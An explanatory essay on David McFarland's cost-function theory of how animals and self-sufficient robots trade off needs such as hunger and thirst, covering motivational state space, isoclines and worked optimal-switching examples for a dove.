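# McFarland's self-sufficient robots and the cost-function theory of motivational trade-offs

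## Why McFarland compared animals with robots that earn their keep

The cost-function theory of motivational trade-offs is an account of how an animal or robot divides its time among needs it cannot meet all at once. David McFarland, an Oxford ethologist (a biologist who studies behaviour), developed it over some four decades, first for animals and later, with several co-authors, for robots too.

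A robot that collects soda cans in an office drains its battery as it works, so at some point it has to drive to the charging station and recharge. While it charges it collects nothing, and people keep leaving cans. The textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science* uses this example and describes how the robot fails when it spends so long charging that more cans pile up than it can clear in the remaining time. A dove eating dry grain has a similar problem, because it gets thirstier as it eats and has to go elsewhere for water.

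When a dove should leave its grain to drink depends on how bad it is to be a little hungrier compared with a little thirstier, and on what it takes to get from the grain to the water. McFarland proposed putting all such losses on one scale, called cost, and asking which division of time keeps the cost low.

### From doves to robots

McFarland became Reader in Animal Behaviour at Oxford's Department of Zoology in 1974 and retired from Oxford in 2000, according to Oxford University Press, his publisher. He then took a two-year post as Professor of Biological Robotics at the University of the West of England. World of Books' *Books by David McFarland* also lists posts in psychology at Durham, Oxford and Pennsylvania.

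McFarland's early work is about animals with two things to do. In 1966 he and A. B. L'Angellier published a study of drinking that interrupts feeding as Barbary doves become full. During the 1970s he wrote about how animals divide their time between rival activities, which he called time-sharing. His subjects included hunger and sex in male rats and the courtship of sticklebacks. In 1976 he and Richard Sibly wrote about the fitness of whole sequences of behaviour. He and Alasdair Houston set out the mathematical framework in *Quantitative Ethology* (1981), describing the animal's situation with a list of changing quantities such as body fat or blood oxygen.

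Robots entered McFarland's work in the early 1990s. The title of a 1992 paper, "Animals as cost-based robots", summarises the programme. In *Intelligent behavior in animals and robots* (1993), McFarland and Thomas Bösser treated animals, people and autonomous robots as one kind of system, a controller with several tasks and one body. McFarland and Emmet Spier wrote two papers published in 1997, including *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*. As later roboticists recount them, both deal with robots that alternate between work and refuelling. McFarland later wrote *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008), a book for a wider public about whether animals or machines have minds, which features many imaginary robots and his dog, Border.

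In the mid-1990s, McFarland thought that students of animal behaviour agreed on what "doing the right thing" is for an animal, but not on how animals manage to do it. Roboticists did not agree even on what the right thing is. Biology could therefore give robotics a standard of success. Robots could help biologists in turn, because an engineer knows what is inside a robot. If a simple mechanism makes a robot behave well, then good behaviour in an animal does not prove that its mechanism is complicated.

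### Cost, benefit, utility and fitness

A cost function assigns each state and activity a number for the actual harm or risk it carries for the animal or robot. Severe thirst gets a high number, and so does crossing open ground where a hawk hunts. Benefit is negative cost. For an animal, harm and risk are ultimately measured by their effect on fitness, roughly the number of descendants that an individual of a given design can expect to leave. Water benefits a dove because dehydration makes it more likely to die before it breeds.

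Economists use "utility" to mean a number that orders options by preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, such numbers exist, and the person prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Wahde (2007), in *Utility and rational decision-making*, gives the example of someone who is indifferent between a certain $30 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If nothing has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, the $30 must have utility 0.5, even though it is less than a third of $100. The 0.5 reflects this person's caution. A bolder person would assign the $30 a lower utility, and the theory allows for both.

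Cost is utility with the sign reversed. Wahde notes that ethologists customarily minimize cost, while economists maximize utility. But what an individual prefers can differ from what is good for it, as when a moth flies to a lamp. An individual's goal function is the quantity that its own machinery tends to minimize or maximize, and this function need not match the true cost function.

### Rational behaviour without rational thought

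In this literature, an animal behaves "rationally" if its choices are consistent with minimizing some cost, whatever goes on inside it. This requirement is much weaker than it sounds, as Wahde shows with *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled creature with no nervous system.

*Stentor* attaches itself to something like a rock and sweeps food into its mouth with tiny hairs called cilia. If a noxious substance drifts in, it can turn away, reverse its cilia, contract and wait, or let go of the rock. Each response takes more energy than the one before. The way *Stentor* chooses among them looks like good judgment, because it tends to start with those that take less energy and move on to the others only if the irritation persists, though it sometimes skips a step.

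A model that Wahde takes from the psychologist John Staddon reproduces the pattern with almost nothing. Feeding has a constant utility. Each avoidance behaviour has a utility U that follows the equation

dU/dt + aU = bX

where X is the strength of the noxious stimulus and a and b are constants that differ from one behaviour to the next. In words: the stimulus pushes U up, and U leaks away again by itself, like water from a bucket with a hole. At every moment the cell does whatever has the highest utility. In Wahde's simulation the noxious substance builds up during feeding until turning away overtakes feeding, then the other three responses follow in order. The substance clears slowly, so the next time round the utilities have not all drained away, and the simulated *Stentor* skips the cheap responses and lets go of the rock at once.

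The four avoidance behaviours have eight adjustable constants between them, and the modeller picks the values that fit, so the model is poor evidence that *Stentor* contains these particular leaky buckets. But it does show that four leaky buckets and a comparison are enough to produce this kind of behaviour without deliberation. Natural selection could have accounted for the costs beforehand by favouring cells whose constants worked well.

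Being rational in this sense is also different from being intelligent. An agent that minimizes a badly chosen quantity is rational but will do badly. McFarland and Bösser defined intelligence by the outcome of behaviour in a particular environment, regardless of the mechanism, so a moth's very simple hearing can count as a lesson in intelligent behaviour.

### Self-sufficiency is one thing and autonomy another

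People who write about robots often use "autonomous" for two different properties, self-sufficiency and autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to obtain enough energy and other necessities to keep going without outside supply. Autonomy is self-control, meaning that what the agent does depends on its own state and nobody can simply dictate it from outside. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, quotes a 1994 text in which McFarland explains that an autonomous agent's motivation and cognition are organized so that "an outside agent cannot obtain sufficient knowledge to control the autonomous agent".

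NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers were self-sufficient but had very little autonomy. They drew their own power from sunlight but, as Wawerla points out, moved only when mission control in Pasadena told them to. *Embodied Cognitive Science* uses the proverbial horse led to water as an example of the reverse case. The horse relies on its rider for some of what it needs, but the rider cannot make it drink. A robot that runs off a power cable is not self-sufficient, however it makes its decisions.

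Wawerla thinks autonomy can be separated from self-sufficiency only up to a point. Whoever refuels a robot can also refuse to, which gives them some control over it, so a high degree of autonomy requires self-sufficiency. That seems right, but it is a point about degree, since the rider's control over the horse is real but incomplete. On McFarland's definition, autonomy depends on how much the would-be controller knows about what goes on inside the agent, so the same robot can be quite autonomous towards a passer-by and hardly at all towards its designer.

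Self-sufficiency also depends on the surroundings. In Wawerla's example, a solar-powered robot in the arctic summer is trivially self-sufficient, while a human on Mars without a spacesuit is not self-sufficient for even a minute. The solar robot has no interesting decision to make, because it charges while it works. A trade-off arises only when a robot cannot gain energy and do its job at the same time.

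A second definition of self-sufficiency ties it more closely to the trade-off. A deficit is how far an internal variable such as energy lies below its ideal level, and an agent is self-sufficient if it avoids deficits from which it can never recover. Ieropoulos, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, requires much the same of his machines, that they avoid irrecoverable deficits in any vital resource, but he calls it energetic autonomy. For a robot with a job, *Embodied Cognitive Science* also counts unfinished work as a deficit, so a robot that keeps its battery charged but neglects the office is not self-sufficient. The can-collecting robot described at the start had a full battery when it failed, but it had an irrecoverable deficit in cans.

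### The market as a stand-in for natural selection

That last point is odd if one thinks of animals. No one employs a dove. What in an animal's life corresponds to the cans?

McFarland's answer rests on what he called the principle of optimal design. In *The point of view of a zoologist*, he says that any system modified in successive versions will tend to evolve towards the best configuration for the pressures acting on those versions. Those pressures come from natural selection for animals and from the market for robots. A lineage of animals whose design wastes energy leaves fewer descendants than rivals that waste less. If a line of robots costs more to buy and run than it earns, nobody buys it and the manufacturer stops making it. An animal's fitness therefore corresponds to something like a robot's profit, and the cans correspond to whatever an animal does with its energy that leads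 to offspring. In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, McFarland still puts his imaginary security robot in a market economy, where it has to pay for itself.

McFarland concluded that, if the principle holds, all successful robots must share certain features. The main ones concern whether the resources a robot needs to stay viable are available, and whether the robot can get at them. Engineers should take both into account when designing its sensors, limbs and decision-making. A laboratory robot with a student to change its batteries is under no such pressure, and McFarland called such machines toys.

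In 1962, the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda had already proposed a working robot that has to feed itself. His Fungus Eater mines uranium ore on a distant planet and lives on the fungi that grow there. According to Wawerla, Toda gave the ore a utility of its own and the fungus only an induced utility, meaning that fungus is worth having because it lets the robot dig more ore. Toda left it unclear what would make the robot dig promptly. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer addressed this in a 1994 version, in which the robot loses its job if it collects ore too slowly. The owner's interests matter just as much to McFarland and Bösser, whom Wawerla cites for the point that the task is the only reason anyone invests in the robot.

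Benedict St Johnston, a robotics researcher at Edinburgh who reviewed the 1993 book in Times Higher Education (*Tin men in pinnies*, 1995), thought the analogy between animals and robots led nowhere. The book's main example is a household robot that divides its time between recharging, washing and putting away the dishes, and cleaning floors and windows. St Johnston objected that no robot of the day could tell a dirty plate from a clean one or dependably find its way back to the charger, and that the theory did not help with either. He felt the stories about animals were there for atmosphere. He was right that the analogy does not tell an engineer how to build a plate detector. It was meant to settle what should count as a cost when the robot has a working plate detector and a half-empty battery, and its answer is whatever reduces the robot's worth to the person who pays for it.

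This is also where the comparison starts to strain, because the person who pays may not care how long the robot lasts. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, worked through a case. A robot moves between a charger and a work site, and its owner values work less the later it comes, so that each time step multiplies the value of work by a factor β, slightly below 1. When the battery runs down, the robot has two sensible options. It can stop with just enough energy to reach the charger, or it can work until it goes dead. Going dead earns a one-off bonus, the work it does with the energy that the drive back would have used. Going back earns all the later shifts, and these are together worth

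R × β^T / (1 − β^T)

where R is the value of the first shift and T the length of a full cycle of charging, travel and work. If a delay of one cycle halves the value of work, the later shifts add up to exactly as much as the first one, and the bonus would have to match that. If the delay cuts the value to a hundredth, as it might when miners are trapped underground, the later shifts add up to about one per cent of the first, and a fairly small bonus beats them. The rational robot then runs itself flat.

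The key difference that Wawerla and Vaughan see here between the purposes of robots and of animals is probably smaller than they suggest. Natural selection does not favour long life for its own sake either. Pacific salmon, for example, evolved to stop feeding, swim upriver, spawn once and die. In both cases, the value of survival depends on what it produces. The remaining difference is that a robot's cost function, unlike an animal's, depends partly on someone's decisions. An owner can change the discount factor at any time or want something foolish, whereas no one sets the conditions under which a salmon leaves descendants.

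### What the comparison is for

McFarland also used the robots to check what people are tempted to believe about animals. In a passage from *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* that OUPblog reprinted, he imagines working with a robot sheepdog whose overriding rule is to keep the flock together. A lame sheep is slowing the others down, and you want to leave it behind, so you tell the robot to go faster. It speeds up slightly, then drops back, as its rule requires. When you tell it again, it surges ahead, leaves the lame sheep and rounds up the rest. The designer later explains that this was a slightly more intelligent model. It is very tempting to say that the robot understood what you wanted. It is just as tempting to say this of Border, a dog who yips and stares at McFarland when she wants to be let out, but only the robot has a designer who can explain what really happened.

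A dove that leaves its grain to drink at the right moment seems to have felt its thirst outgrow its hunger, and people who get up from dinner to fetch a glass of water would say something like this happens in them. McFarland contrasted this hedonic picture, in which the animal explicitly maximizes felt pleasure, with an automaton picture, in which the best compromise comes about automatically. *Stentor* makes it hard to hold that good trade-offs require thought. McFarland's models of cost and choice eventually lead to a separate question, whether an animal or a robot must feel anything to balance its needs as well as a cost function requires.

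## Motivational state space: how needs and opportunities are represented

To judge whether a dove leaves its grain at the right moment, we need a way to describe the dove's condition at that moment. McFarland and his colleagues represented this condition as a point in a space, with a coordinate for each quantity that describes it. McFarland and Houston (1981) called this the state space approach in *Quantitative ethology*.

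### The body as a point

The simplest space describes only the body. *Utility and rational decision-making* draws one with two axes, for the body's water and nutrients, and calls it a physiological space. Describing a real animal takes many more axes, for temperature, salt, oxygen and so on, but two are enough to show how the space works.

This space has an ideal point, where every variable has its best value. It is convenient to put that point at the origin and let each axis measure a deficit. A dove at (30, 10) is then 30 units short of energy and 10 units short of water. Some axes must extend in both directions from the origin, because a body can be too hot as well as too cold.

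The lethal boundary lies far from the ideal point, and an animal whose state crosses it dies. If each shortage killed independently of the others, the boundary would be a box, and the dove would die at 100 units of hunger however much water it had. Real boundaries probably have a more complicated shape. The temperature that kills an animal, for example, may depend on how much energy, water or oxygen it has. Similarly, a badly dehydrated dove may die of hunger that it would otherwise survive.

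An animal's behaviour moves the point that represents its state. Suppose that eating dry grain lowers the dove's energy deficit by 2 units a minute and raises its water deficit by half a unit a minute. A dove that starts at (40, 20) and eats for ten minutes reaches (20, 25). A two-minute walk to the water adds one unit to each deficit, which moves the dove to (21, 26). Drinking then lowers the water deficit by 6 units a minute while the energy deficit rises by half a unit a minute, so four minutes of drinking brings the dove to (23, 2). These numbers are invented, but real paths zigzag in the same way, because each activity moves the point in a different direction and none leads straight to the origin.

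The distance the point moves in each minute of an activity depends on the surroundings. If grain is sparse, a minute of pecking moves the point less far. If grain is so sparse that pecking uses more energy than it brings in, the point moves outwards and the dove starves even though it is eating. The point also moves while the dove rests, because both deficits grow.

The space has no built-in measure of how bad a position is, so a cost function has to supply one. The coordinates alone don't determine whether a dove at (20, 25) is worse off than one at (25, 20), because a unit of energy and a unit of water are different things.

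### What the surroundings add

Two doves with the same deficits will behave differently if one is standing next to a pond. To predict what a dove does, we need extra axes for the cues it perceives around it. The combination of deficits and cues is its motivational state, and the space of all such combinations is its motivational state space. For a dove with two needs and a cue for each, this space has four axes. Wahde draws a two-dimensional slice of such a space, with thirst on one axis and the availability of water on the other.

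Strictly, the second axis should be cue strength rather than availability. Availability is the rate at which the dove could take in water, but the dove must rely on signs of it, such as a glint or a remembered place. A sheet of glass can produce a strong cue even when there is no water.

The dove's knowledge of its own body is also indirect. Tyrrell's doctoral thesis, *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993), which tested theories of animal decision-making in a simulated world, defines internal stimuli as perceptions, such as perceived water deficit and perceived body temperature. So the deficits in motivational space are the ones the nervous system registers, and they can be inaccurate. The lethal boundary belongs to physiological space, because severe dehydration kills an animal even if it feels only mild thirst.

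Deficits change gradually, but cues can also move the point suddenly. When a dove turns its head and sees a pond, the point moves a long way along the water-cue axis in a fraction of a second. How far it moves should depend on how good the pond looks. One model that Tyrrell tested, by the computer scientist Pattie Maes, used yes-or-no sensors, such as one that detects whether the food stimulus exceeds 0.3. The simulated animal then can't distinguish a food stimulus of 0.35 from one of 0.95, and Tyrrell considers this a loss of information needed for a good decision.

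Some influences do not fit neatly as either internal deficits or external cues. Tyrrell mentions daily rhythms, which come from an internal clock that daylight keeps resetting, and an animal's uncertainty about where it is, which grows until it meets a landmark it recognizes. These can have axes of their own. Danger is harder to represent, because a hawk is a strong cue with no matching deficit in the body. *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics*, by Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues, lists threats as well as bodily needs among the causes of behaviour. Pairing one deficit with one cue works best for hunger and thirst, the needs that McFarland's doves and refuelling robots have to balance.

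### Lines of equal tendency

Even a modest motivational space is far too large for an animal to store the right action for every point. Tyrrell puts the number of possible states in his simulated world at around 10^100. An animal therefore needs a rule for calculating, from the coordinates of its present state, how strongly that state favours each activity. Ethologists call this strength the tendency to perform the activity.

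A motivational isocline is a line that joins all states with the same tendency, as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height. A very thirsty dove that sees a muddy trickle and a slightly thirsty dove that sees a clear pond are on the same drinking isocline if they are equally inclined to drink.

The shape of the isocline depends on how deficit and cue combine. Write D for the deficit, C for the cue strength and T for the tendency. If the two multiply, T = D × C. Holding T at some constant k gives

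D = k / C

which is a hyperbola. When the cue is half as strong, the animal needs twice the deficit to be equally inclined to act. If the two add, T = D + C, and holding T constant gives

D = k − C

which is a straight line. A cue that is weaker by one unit then takes exactly one more unit of deficit to make up for it, whether the animal is nearly full or nearly starving.

The table compares one feeding isocline of each kind, chosen so that both pass through the point where hunger and cue strength are both 4.

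| Cue strength of the food | Hunger needed if they multiply | Hunger needed if they add |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 16 | 7 |
| 0 | no hunger is enough | 8 |

The two rules hardly differ in the middle of the table, but their predictions for a hungry animal facing poor food are very different. Under the product rule, the hunger needed to start eating rises steeply as the food gets worse, and with no food cue the animal will not try to eat however hungry it is. Under the sum rule, poor food raises the hunger needed by a fixed amount, so a hungry enough animal will try to eat even when there is nothing there. A completely full animal will also eat under this rule if the food looks good enough.

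The product and the sum also respond differently to better food. If the cue gets stronger by one unit, the product grows by D, so better food matters more to a hungry animal than to a nearly full one. The sum grows by one unit for both animals.

According to Tyrrell, McFarland argued in 1985 that some stimuli add and others multiply, and illustrated this with the size of an egg and its distance from the nest. Tyrrell thinks neither rule works for getting food. The sum can be above zero when the animal is full. The product is zero when no food is in sight, even if the animal is close to starving and ought to look for some.

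The objection to the product is weaker than it looks, because "getting food" covers activities with different cues. The product is right for eating fruit, since an animal can't eat fruit that isn't there, and Tyrrell's own simulated animal multiplies hunger by the food cue in that case. The relevant cue for searching is the chance of finding food, which is rarely zero even when no food is in view. In one of Tyrrell's designs, hunger multiplies a separate stimulus for exploring that doesn't depend on visible food, so a starving animal still explores under a product rule.

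### One beak for eating and drinking

A dove has only one beak, so it cannot eat and drink at the same time. The tendencies to eat and to drink may arise separately, but they have to meet somewhere before the muscles move, and only one can control what the dove does. McFarland and Sibly called this meeting point the "behavioural final common path" in a 1975 paper of that title. The name echoes "final common path", the physiologist Charles Sherrington's term for the nerve cells that every reflex must go through to reach a muscle. Tyrrell adopts the idea and defines an action as something that excludes all other actions at that level because they make incompatible demands on the body.

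The argument is sound, but it shows only that a comparison takes place, not that any part of the brain surveys the options and picks one. Tyrrell describes a network by Ludlow that makes the comparison with just two nerve cells, each of which inhibits the other. The cell with more input fires and silences the other. If the silenced cell's input later grows enough to overcome the inhibition, that cell fires and silences the first.

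The stronger the inhibition, the less readily the network switches. Suppose each cell's output equals its input minus w times the other cell's output, where w is the strength of the inhibition. While the eating cell is active with an input of 10, the drinking cell stays silent until its input passes 10 × w. If w is 1, the drinking cell takes over as soon as thirst exceeds hunger. If w is 1.2, its input has to pass 12, so the dove keeps eating for a while after thirst has become stronger than hunger. This delay can be useful because walking between grain and water takes time and energy.

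The argument also doesn't specify at what stage the needs are compared. In many models the needs compete first, and only the winning need influences the action. Tyrrell shows how this can lead to a worse choice, using the example of an animal with a dangerous spot to its north and food to its west. If avoiding danger wins, the animal goes south, directly away from the danger, and gets no food. If both needs contribute to the choice of direction, it goes west and reaches the food without getting any closer to the danger. Tyrrell concludes that the choice should be made as late as possible, only at the level of actions. This hardly matters for a dove choosing between a dish of grain and a bowl of water on opposite sides of a cage, because no direction serves both needs.

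Wahde notes that when two tendencies compete, a switch in behaviour, for example from eating to drinking, can occur where an isocline for one crosses an isocline for the other. More exactly, the switch occurs where the crossing isoclines represent equal tendencies. Joining these points gives a boundary with eating on one side and drinking on the other. This boundary need not coincide with the optimal switching line, which depends on the cost function.

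The two ways of combining deficit and cue put this boundary in different places. Suppose the food cue is 4 and the water cue is 2. Under the product rule, the tendencies are equal when

4 × hunger = 2 × thirst

so the dove switches to drinking when its thirst is twice its hunger. At a hunger of 2 that means a thirst of 4, and at a hunger of 20 it means a thirst of 40. Under the sum rule they are equal when

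hunger + 4 = thirst + 2

so the dove switches when its thirst is 2 units ahead of its hunger, at 4 in the first case and at 22 in the second. If the grain improves, the product rule makes the boundary swing round the ideal point like the hand of a clock. The sum rule makes it slide sideways and keep its slope.

### Measuring hunger

Sibly's paper of the same year, *How incentive and deficit determine feeding tendency*, dealt with this question in doves. These predictions are harder to test than they look because nobody can measure hunger or tendency directly.

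Choice tests avoid part of the problem because they compare one tendency directly with another. An experimenter could keep a dove's thirst and the water it is offered the same, vary its hunger and the quality of its grain, and look for the combinations at which it is as likely to eat as to drink. At each of these combinations, the tendency to eat equals the same fixed tendency to drink, so they all lie on one feeding isocline. The method requires the tendency to drink to stay constant, which takes some care with doves because one that has eaten less dry grain will usually be less thirsty too.

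Drawing the isocline still requires choosing scales for its axes. In mid-twentieth-century psychology, the usual scale for hunger was hours without food. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* describes how experimenters established a "drive" by depriving an animal for a stated number of hours and then measured its behaviour. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that drive was some function of those hours, but he left the function to be determined by later experiments. An animal that has gone twenty hours without food is not necessarily twice as hungry as one that has gone ten.

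This matters because changing the scale can turn multiplication into addition. If T = D × C, then taking logarithms gives

log T = log D + log C

and this is a sum. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the hyperbola in the table becomes a straight line, and the boundary that swung round the ideal point now slides sideways. The animal does nothing different. It still performs whichever activity has the greater tendency, because the larger of two numbers also has the larger logarithm. So a researcher who finds a straight isocline and another who finds a hyperbola may have studied identical doves and measured hunger differently.

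Zero is the exception because it has no logarithm. If the animal's deficit or the availability of food can truly be zero, the product rule makes the tendency zero at that point, whatever the other factor is, and no rescaling can turn that into an ordinary sum. Tyrrell's complaints about the full animal and the starving one both concern zeros, so they are more informative than the shape of a curve would be.

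Cox (1976), in *Eight drive-reward combinations*, came close to testing whether the tendency to respond is zero when either hunger or incentive is zero. He trained eight groups of twelve rats to run down a runway, hungry or full, with or without food. In the first phase, responding increased only in the groups that were hungry and also got food. This is the expected result if hunger and incentive multiply, and if a full rat counts as having zero hunger and an empty runway as offering zero incentive. But adding hunger and incentive can give the same result if the tendency has to pass a threshold before the rat speeds up, and neither hunger nor food alone is enough to reach it. The rats also had to learn over many runs whether the runway contained food, so the result reflects learning as well as motivation.

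There is a better test, which needs no scale at all. Take three levels of hunger (mild, moderate and severe) and three qualities of grain (poor, middling and good). Suppose an experimenter finds that

- mild hunger with middling grain gives the same tendency to eat as moderate hunger with poor grain, and
- moderate hunger with good grain gives the same tendency as severe hunger with middling grain.

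Hunger and grain can be tested for additivity if two matches hold: mild hunger with middling grain gives the same tendency as moderate hunger with poor grain, and moderate hunger with good grain gives the same tendency as severe hunger with middling grain. If hunger and grain add on any scale, mild hunger with good grain must then give the same tendency as severe hunger with poor grain, because moderate hunger and middling grain cancel when the two matches are written as sums and added together. The same result must hold if hunger and grain multiply as positive numbers, because the logarithm of their product is a sum. If real doves fail this test, both rules are wrong on every scale. If they pass, hunger and grain may well add or multiply, but the test can't distinguish between the two. The general theory of such tests is called conjoint measurement.

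Houston and McFarland devoted a 1976 paper to the measurement of motivational variables. A theory of trade-offs must also make different motivations comparable, and a good scale for feeding does not make feeding comparable with drinking. Suppose a dove has a hunger of 4 and a food cue of 2, and a thirst of 3 and a water cue of 3. Under the product rule, its tendencies to eat and drink are 8 and 9, so it drinks. If both tendencies are squared, it still drinks, because 81 is more than 64. If only the tendency to eat is squared, the dove eats, because 64 is more than 9. Rescaling feeding alone therefore changes the predicted behaviour, even though the feeding isoclines keep their shape.

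Tyrrell's simulation had this problem. One design set the strength of each action by adding the inputs from all the needs that favoured it. Moving is useful for nearly everything (reaching food, fleeing, exploring), so movements received more inputs than any other action and were always chosen. The simulated animal spent all its time walking and never ate, drank or mated. Tyrrell then penalized actions whose benefits were delayed or unreliable, but with these penalties, an animal very short of food would not approach food it could clearly see. A third version, with milder penalties and a rule that did not simply add the inputs, averaged 8.31 over four versions of the simulated world. The next best mechanism, based on the older theory of drives, averaged 6.23.

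## From a cost function to a rule of choice

An animal can trade hunger against thirst only if both are measured on one scale. A cost function provides that scale by measuring the harm each does. In "On the fitness of behavior sequences" (1976), Sibly and McFarland used such a function to look for the sequence of activities with the lowest total cost, and arrived at a simple rule for choosing between eating and drinking.

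The simplest version has a food deficit x1 and a water deficit x2. At every moment the animal incurs cost at the rate

K1·x1² + K2·x2²

where K1 and K2 are constants for how harmful each kind of deficit is. Eating lowers x1 by r1 units a minute and drinking lowers x2 by r2 units a minute, but the animal can do only one at a time. The total cost of a sequence is this rate added up over time. If K1 is 1, carrying a food deficit of 10 for five minutes costs 100 × 5, or 500.

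Later accounts in robotics describe Sibly and McFarland's own rule as having separate factors for how much of the resource there is and how fast the animal can take it in. Here the gain rate r combines the two, so this version of the rule has one factor fewer.

### Why square the deficits?

Squaring makes the cost rise disproportionately as a deficit grows. The square rises by 3 when a deficit goes from 1 to 2, but by 101 when it goes from 50 to 51. The same sip of water therefore lowers the cost far more for a parched dove than for a slightly thirsty one.

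The risk from a deficit in the body rises in roughly this way, slowly at first and then steeply. A dove slightly short of water is in hardly any danger, but one close to the lethal boundary could die if a hawk kept it from the pond for an hour. Many curves have this shape, and by later accounts Sibly and McFarland chose the square for mathematical convenience. McFarland and Bösser also used quadratic costs to model simple choices in robots, according to *Utility and rational decision-making*.

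The squared deficit represents death poorly, though. If a water deficit of 100 kills, the cost rate there is 10,000, which is high but finite, and it rises smoothly past that point. An animal that minimized only this cost might accept a fatal deficit if that saved enough cost elsewhere. The formula is reasonable only for an animal that stays well inside the lethal boundary.

### Which comes first

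Suppose a dove has a food deficit of 30 and a water deficit of 50, written (30, 50). Eating lowers the food deficit by 2 a minute, and drinking lowers the water deficit by 1 a minute. Neither deficit grows, and K1 and K2 are both 1.

Suppose the dove is going to eat for one minute and drink for one minute. It ends up at (28, 49) in either order, but the order determines where it is after the first minute. If it eats first, it is at (28, 50), where the cost rate is 3,284. If it drinks first, it is at (30, 49), where the cost rate is 3,301. The total cost over the two minutes is 17 lower if it eats first.

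The same comparison works for any two short stretches of eating and drinking. Eating first gets rid of r1 units of hunger sooner, and each of those units was adding about 2·K1·x1 to the cost rate, because that is the slope of the squared cost. Drinking first gets rid of r2 units of thirst sooner, each worth about 2·K2·x2. The 2s cancel, so the dove should eat first if

K1·r1·x1 > K2·r2·x2

and drink first if the inequality goes the other way. Swapping any neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order lowers the total, so the best sequence contains no such pair.

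As the dove eats, x1 shrinks, and so does the left-hand product. Eventually the dove reaches a state where

K1·r1·x1 = K2·r2·x2

These states form the optimal switching line, a straight line through the ideal point. Eating and drinking are equally good on this line, but doing a little of either makes the other the better choice. The dove therefore moves down the line towards the ideal point, dividing its time between the two so that the products stay equal.

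### The maximum principle

Swapping neighbours in a sequence shows that small changes of order can't improve it. The maximum principle, which Lev Pontryagin and his coworkers developed in the late 1950s, can check the whole path at once. *Nonlinear and Dynamic Optimization* (2018) ranks it among the biggest successes of optimal control, the mathematics of steering a changing system to minimize a cost function.

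Let u be the share of its time that the dove spends eating at a given moment, so that 1 − u is the share it spends drinking. Give each deficit a shadow price, p1 for food and p2 for water. The shadow price is how much the total remaining cost would fall if that deficit were one unit smaller now. According to the principle, the best u at each moment is the one that minimizes

H = K1·x1² + K2·x2² − p1·r1·u − p2·r2·(1 − u)

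which is the present cost rate minus the value of the deficits that the dove is removing per minute. (Pontryagin's version has the signs reversed, which is why it is a maximum principle.) Only the last two terms contain u. If p1·r1 is greater than p2·r2, the dove should do nothing but eat. If it is smaller, the dove should do nothing but drink.

The limits on u matter here, since a dove can only spend between none and all of its time eating. *Lecture Note for Bounded Controls in Continuous-Time and Control of Several Variables* (Wang, 2026) explains how the principle changes when the control has limits. It distinguishes building the limits into the conditions for the best path from ignoring them and trimming the answer afterwards. Trimming won't work for the dove because H is a straight line in u, so without limits the dove could always do better by eating faster, and there would be no best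 u to trim.

To get from shadow prices to the switching line, notice that a unit of hunger removed now stays removed. It saves 2·K1·x1 per minute for as long as the hunger would have lasted, and p1 is the sum of these savings. As time passes there is less left to save, so p1 falls at the rate 2·K1·x1 and p2 falls at the rate 2·K2·x2. The dove can share its time only while p1·r1 and p2·r2 are equal. For them to stay equal they must fall equally fast, which requires

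2·K1·r1·x1 = 2·K2·r2·x2

and this is the line from before.

For the dove at (30, 50), the shadow prices are 1,700 for a unit of hunger and 3,375 for a unit of thirst. Eating removes two units of hunger a minute, worth 3,400, and drinking removes one unit of thirst a minute, worth 3,375, so the dove should eat, though by a small margin.

### Sixty-five minutes of eating and drinking

At the start, the two products are 2 × 30 = 60 for eating and 1 × 50 = 50 for drinking, so the dove eats. Each minute of eating lowers the eating product by 4. After 2.5 minutes both products are 50, and the dove has reached the switching line at (25, 50).

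On this line the water deficit is always twice the food deficit, so thirst has to fall twice as fast as hunger. Drinking reduces thirst half as fast as eating reduces hunger, so the dove has to drink for four times as long as it eats, spending 80% of its time drinking and 20% eating. Hunger then falls by 0.4 a minute and thirst by 0.8, and both reach zero 62.5 minutes later, 65 minutes after the start.

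The table compares this policy with three simpler ones.

| Policy | What the dove does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Larger product first | Eats for 2.5 minutes, then shares its time 20:80 | 73,250 |
| Largest deficit first | Drinks for 20 minutes, then gives a third of its time to eating | 77,667 |
| Eat to satiety, then drink | Eats for 15 minutes, then drinks for 50 | 83,667 |
| Drink to satiety, then eat | Drinks for 50 minutes, then eats for 15 | 91,167 |

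Every policy takes 65 minutes, because the dove needs 15 minutes of eating and 50 of drinking in any order. The policies differ in total cost only because of how long the dove carries each deficit. A dove that deals with its largest deficit first spends the first 20 minutes drinking. Its food deficit stays at 30 during that time, though it could have reduced that deficit twice as fast as its water deficit.

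The "largest deficit first" policy has a total cost only 6% higher than the best policy, even though it begins with the opposite activity. Drinking to satiety first has a total cost 24% higher than the best policy. With differences this small near the optimum, natural selection might favour the best rule only weakly, and a dove that uses a rough rule could be hard to distinguish from one that uses the best rule. To tell them apart, an experimenter should make the gain rates very unequal, because the two policies are identical when K1·r1 equals K2·r2.

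### Other cost functions

If the cost rate were instead linear, K1·x1 + K2·x2, each extra unit of thirst would add the same amount to it. Swapping the order of a stretch of eating and a stretch of drinking would then change the total cost by an amount that depends on K1·r1 and K2·r2 but not on the deficits. The dove should therefore finish the activity with the larger K·r before starting the other.

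In the example, K1·r1 is 2 and K2·r2 is 1, so a dove with a linear cost eats to satiety and then drinks. It would eat first even at (1, 90), when it is barely hungry and badly dehydrated. Starting from (30, 50), eating first gives a total linear cost of 2,225, compared with 2,975 for drinking first and 2,537.5 for the policy that was best under the quadratic cost. The linear cost therefore sets the order in which the dove clears its needs, rather than a balance between them. Factory schedulers use the same rule when each waiting job has a fixed cost per hour.

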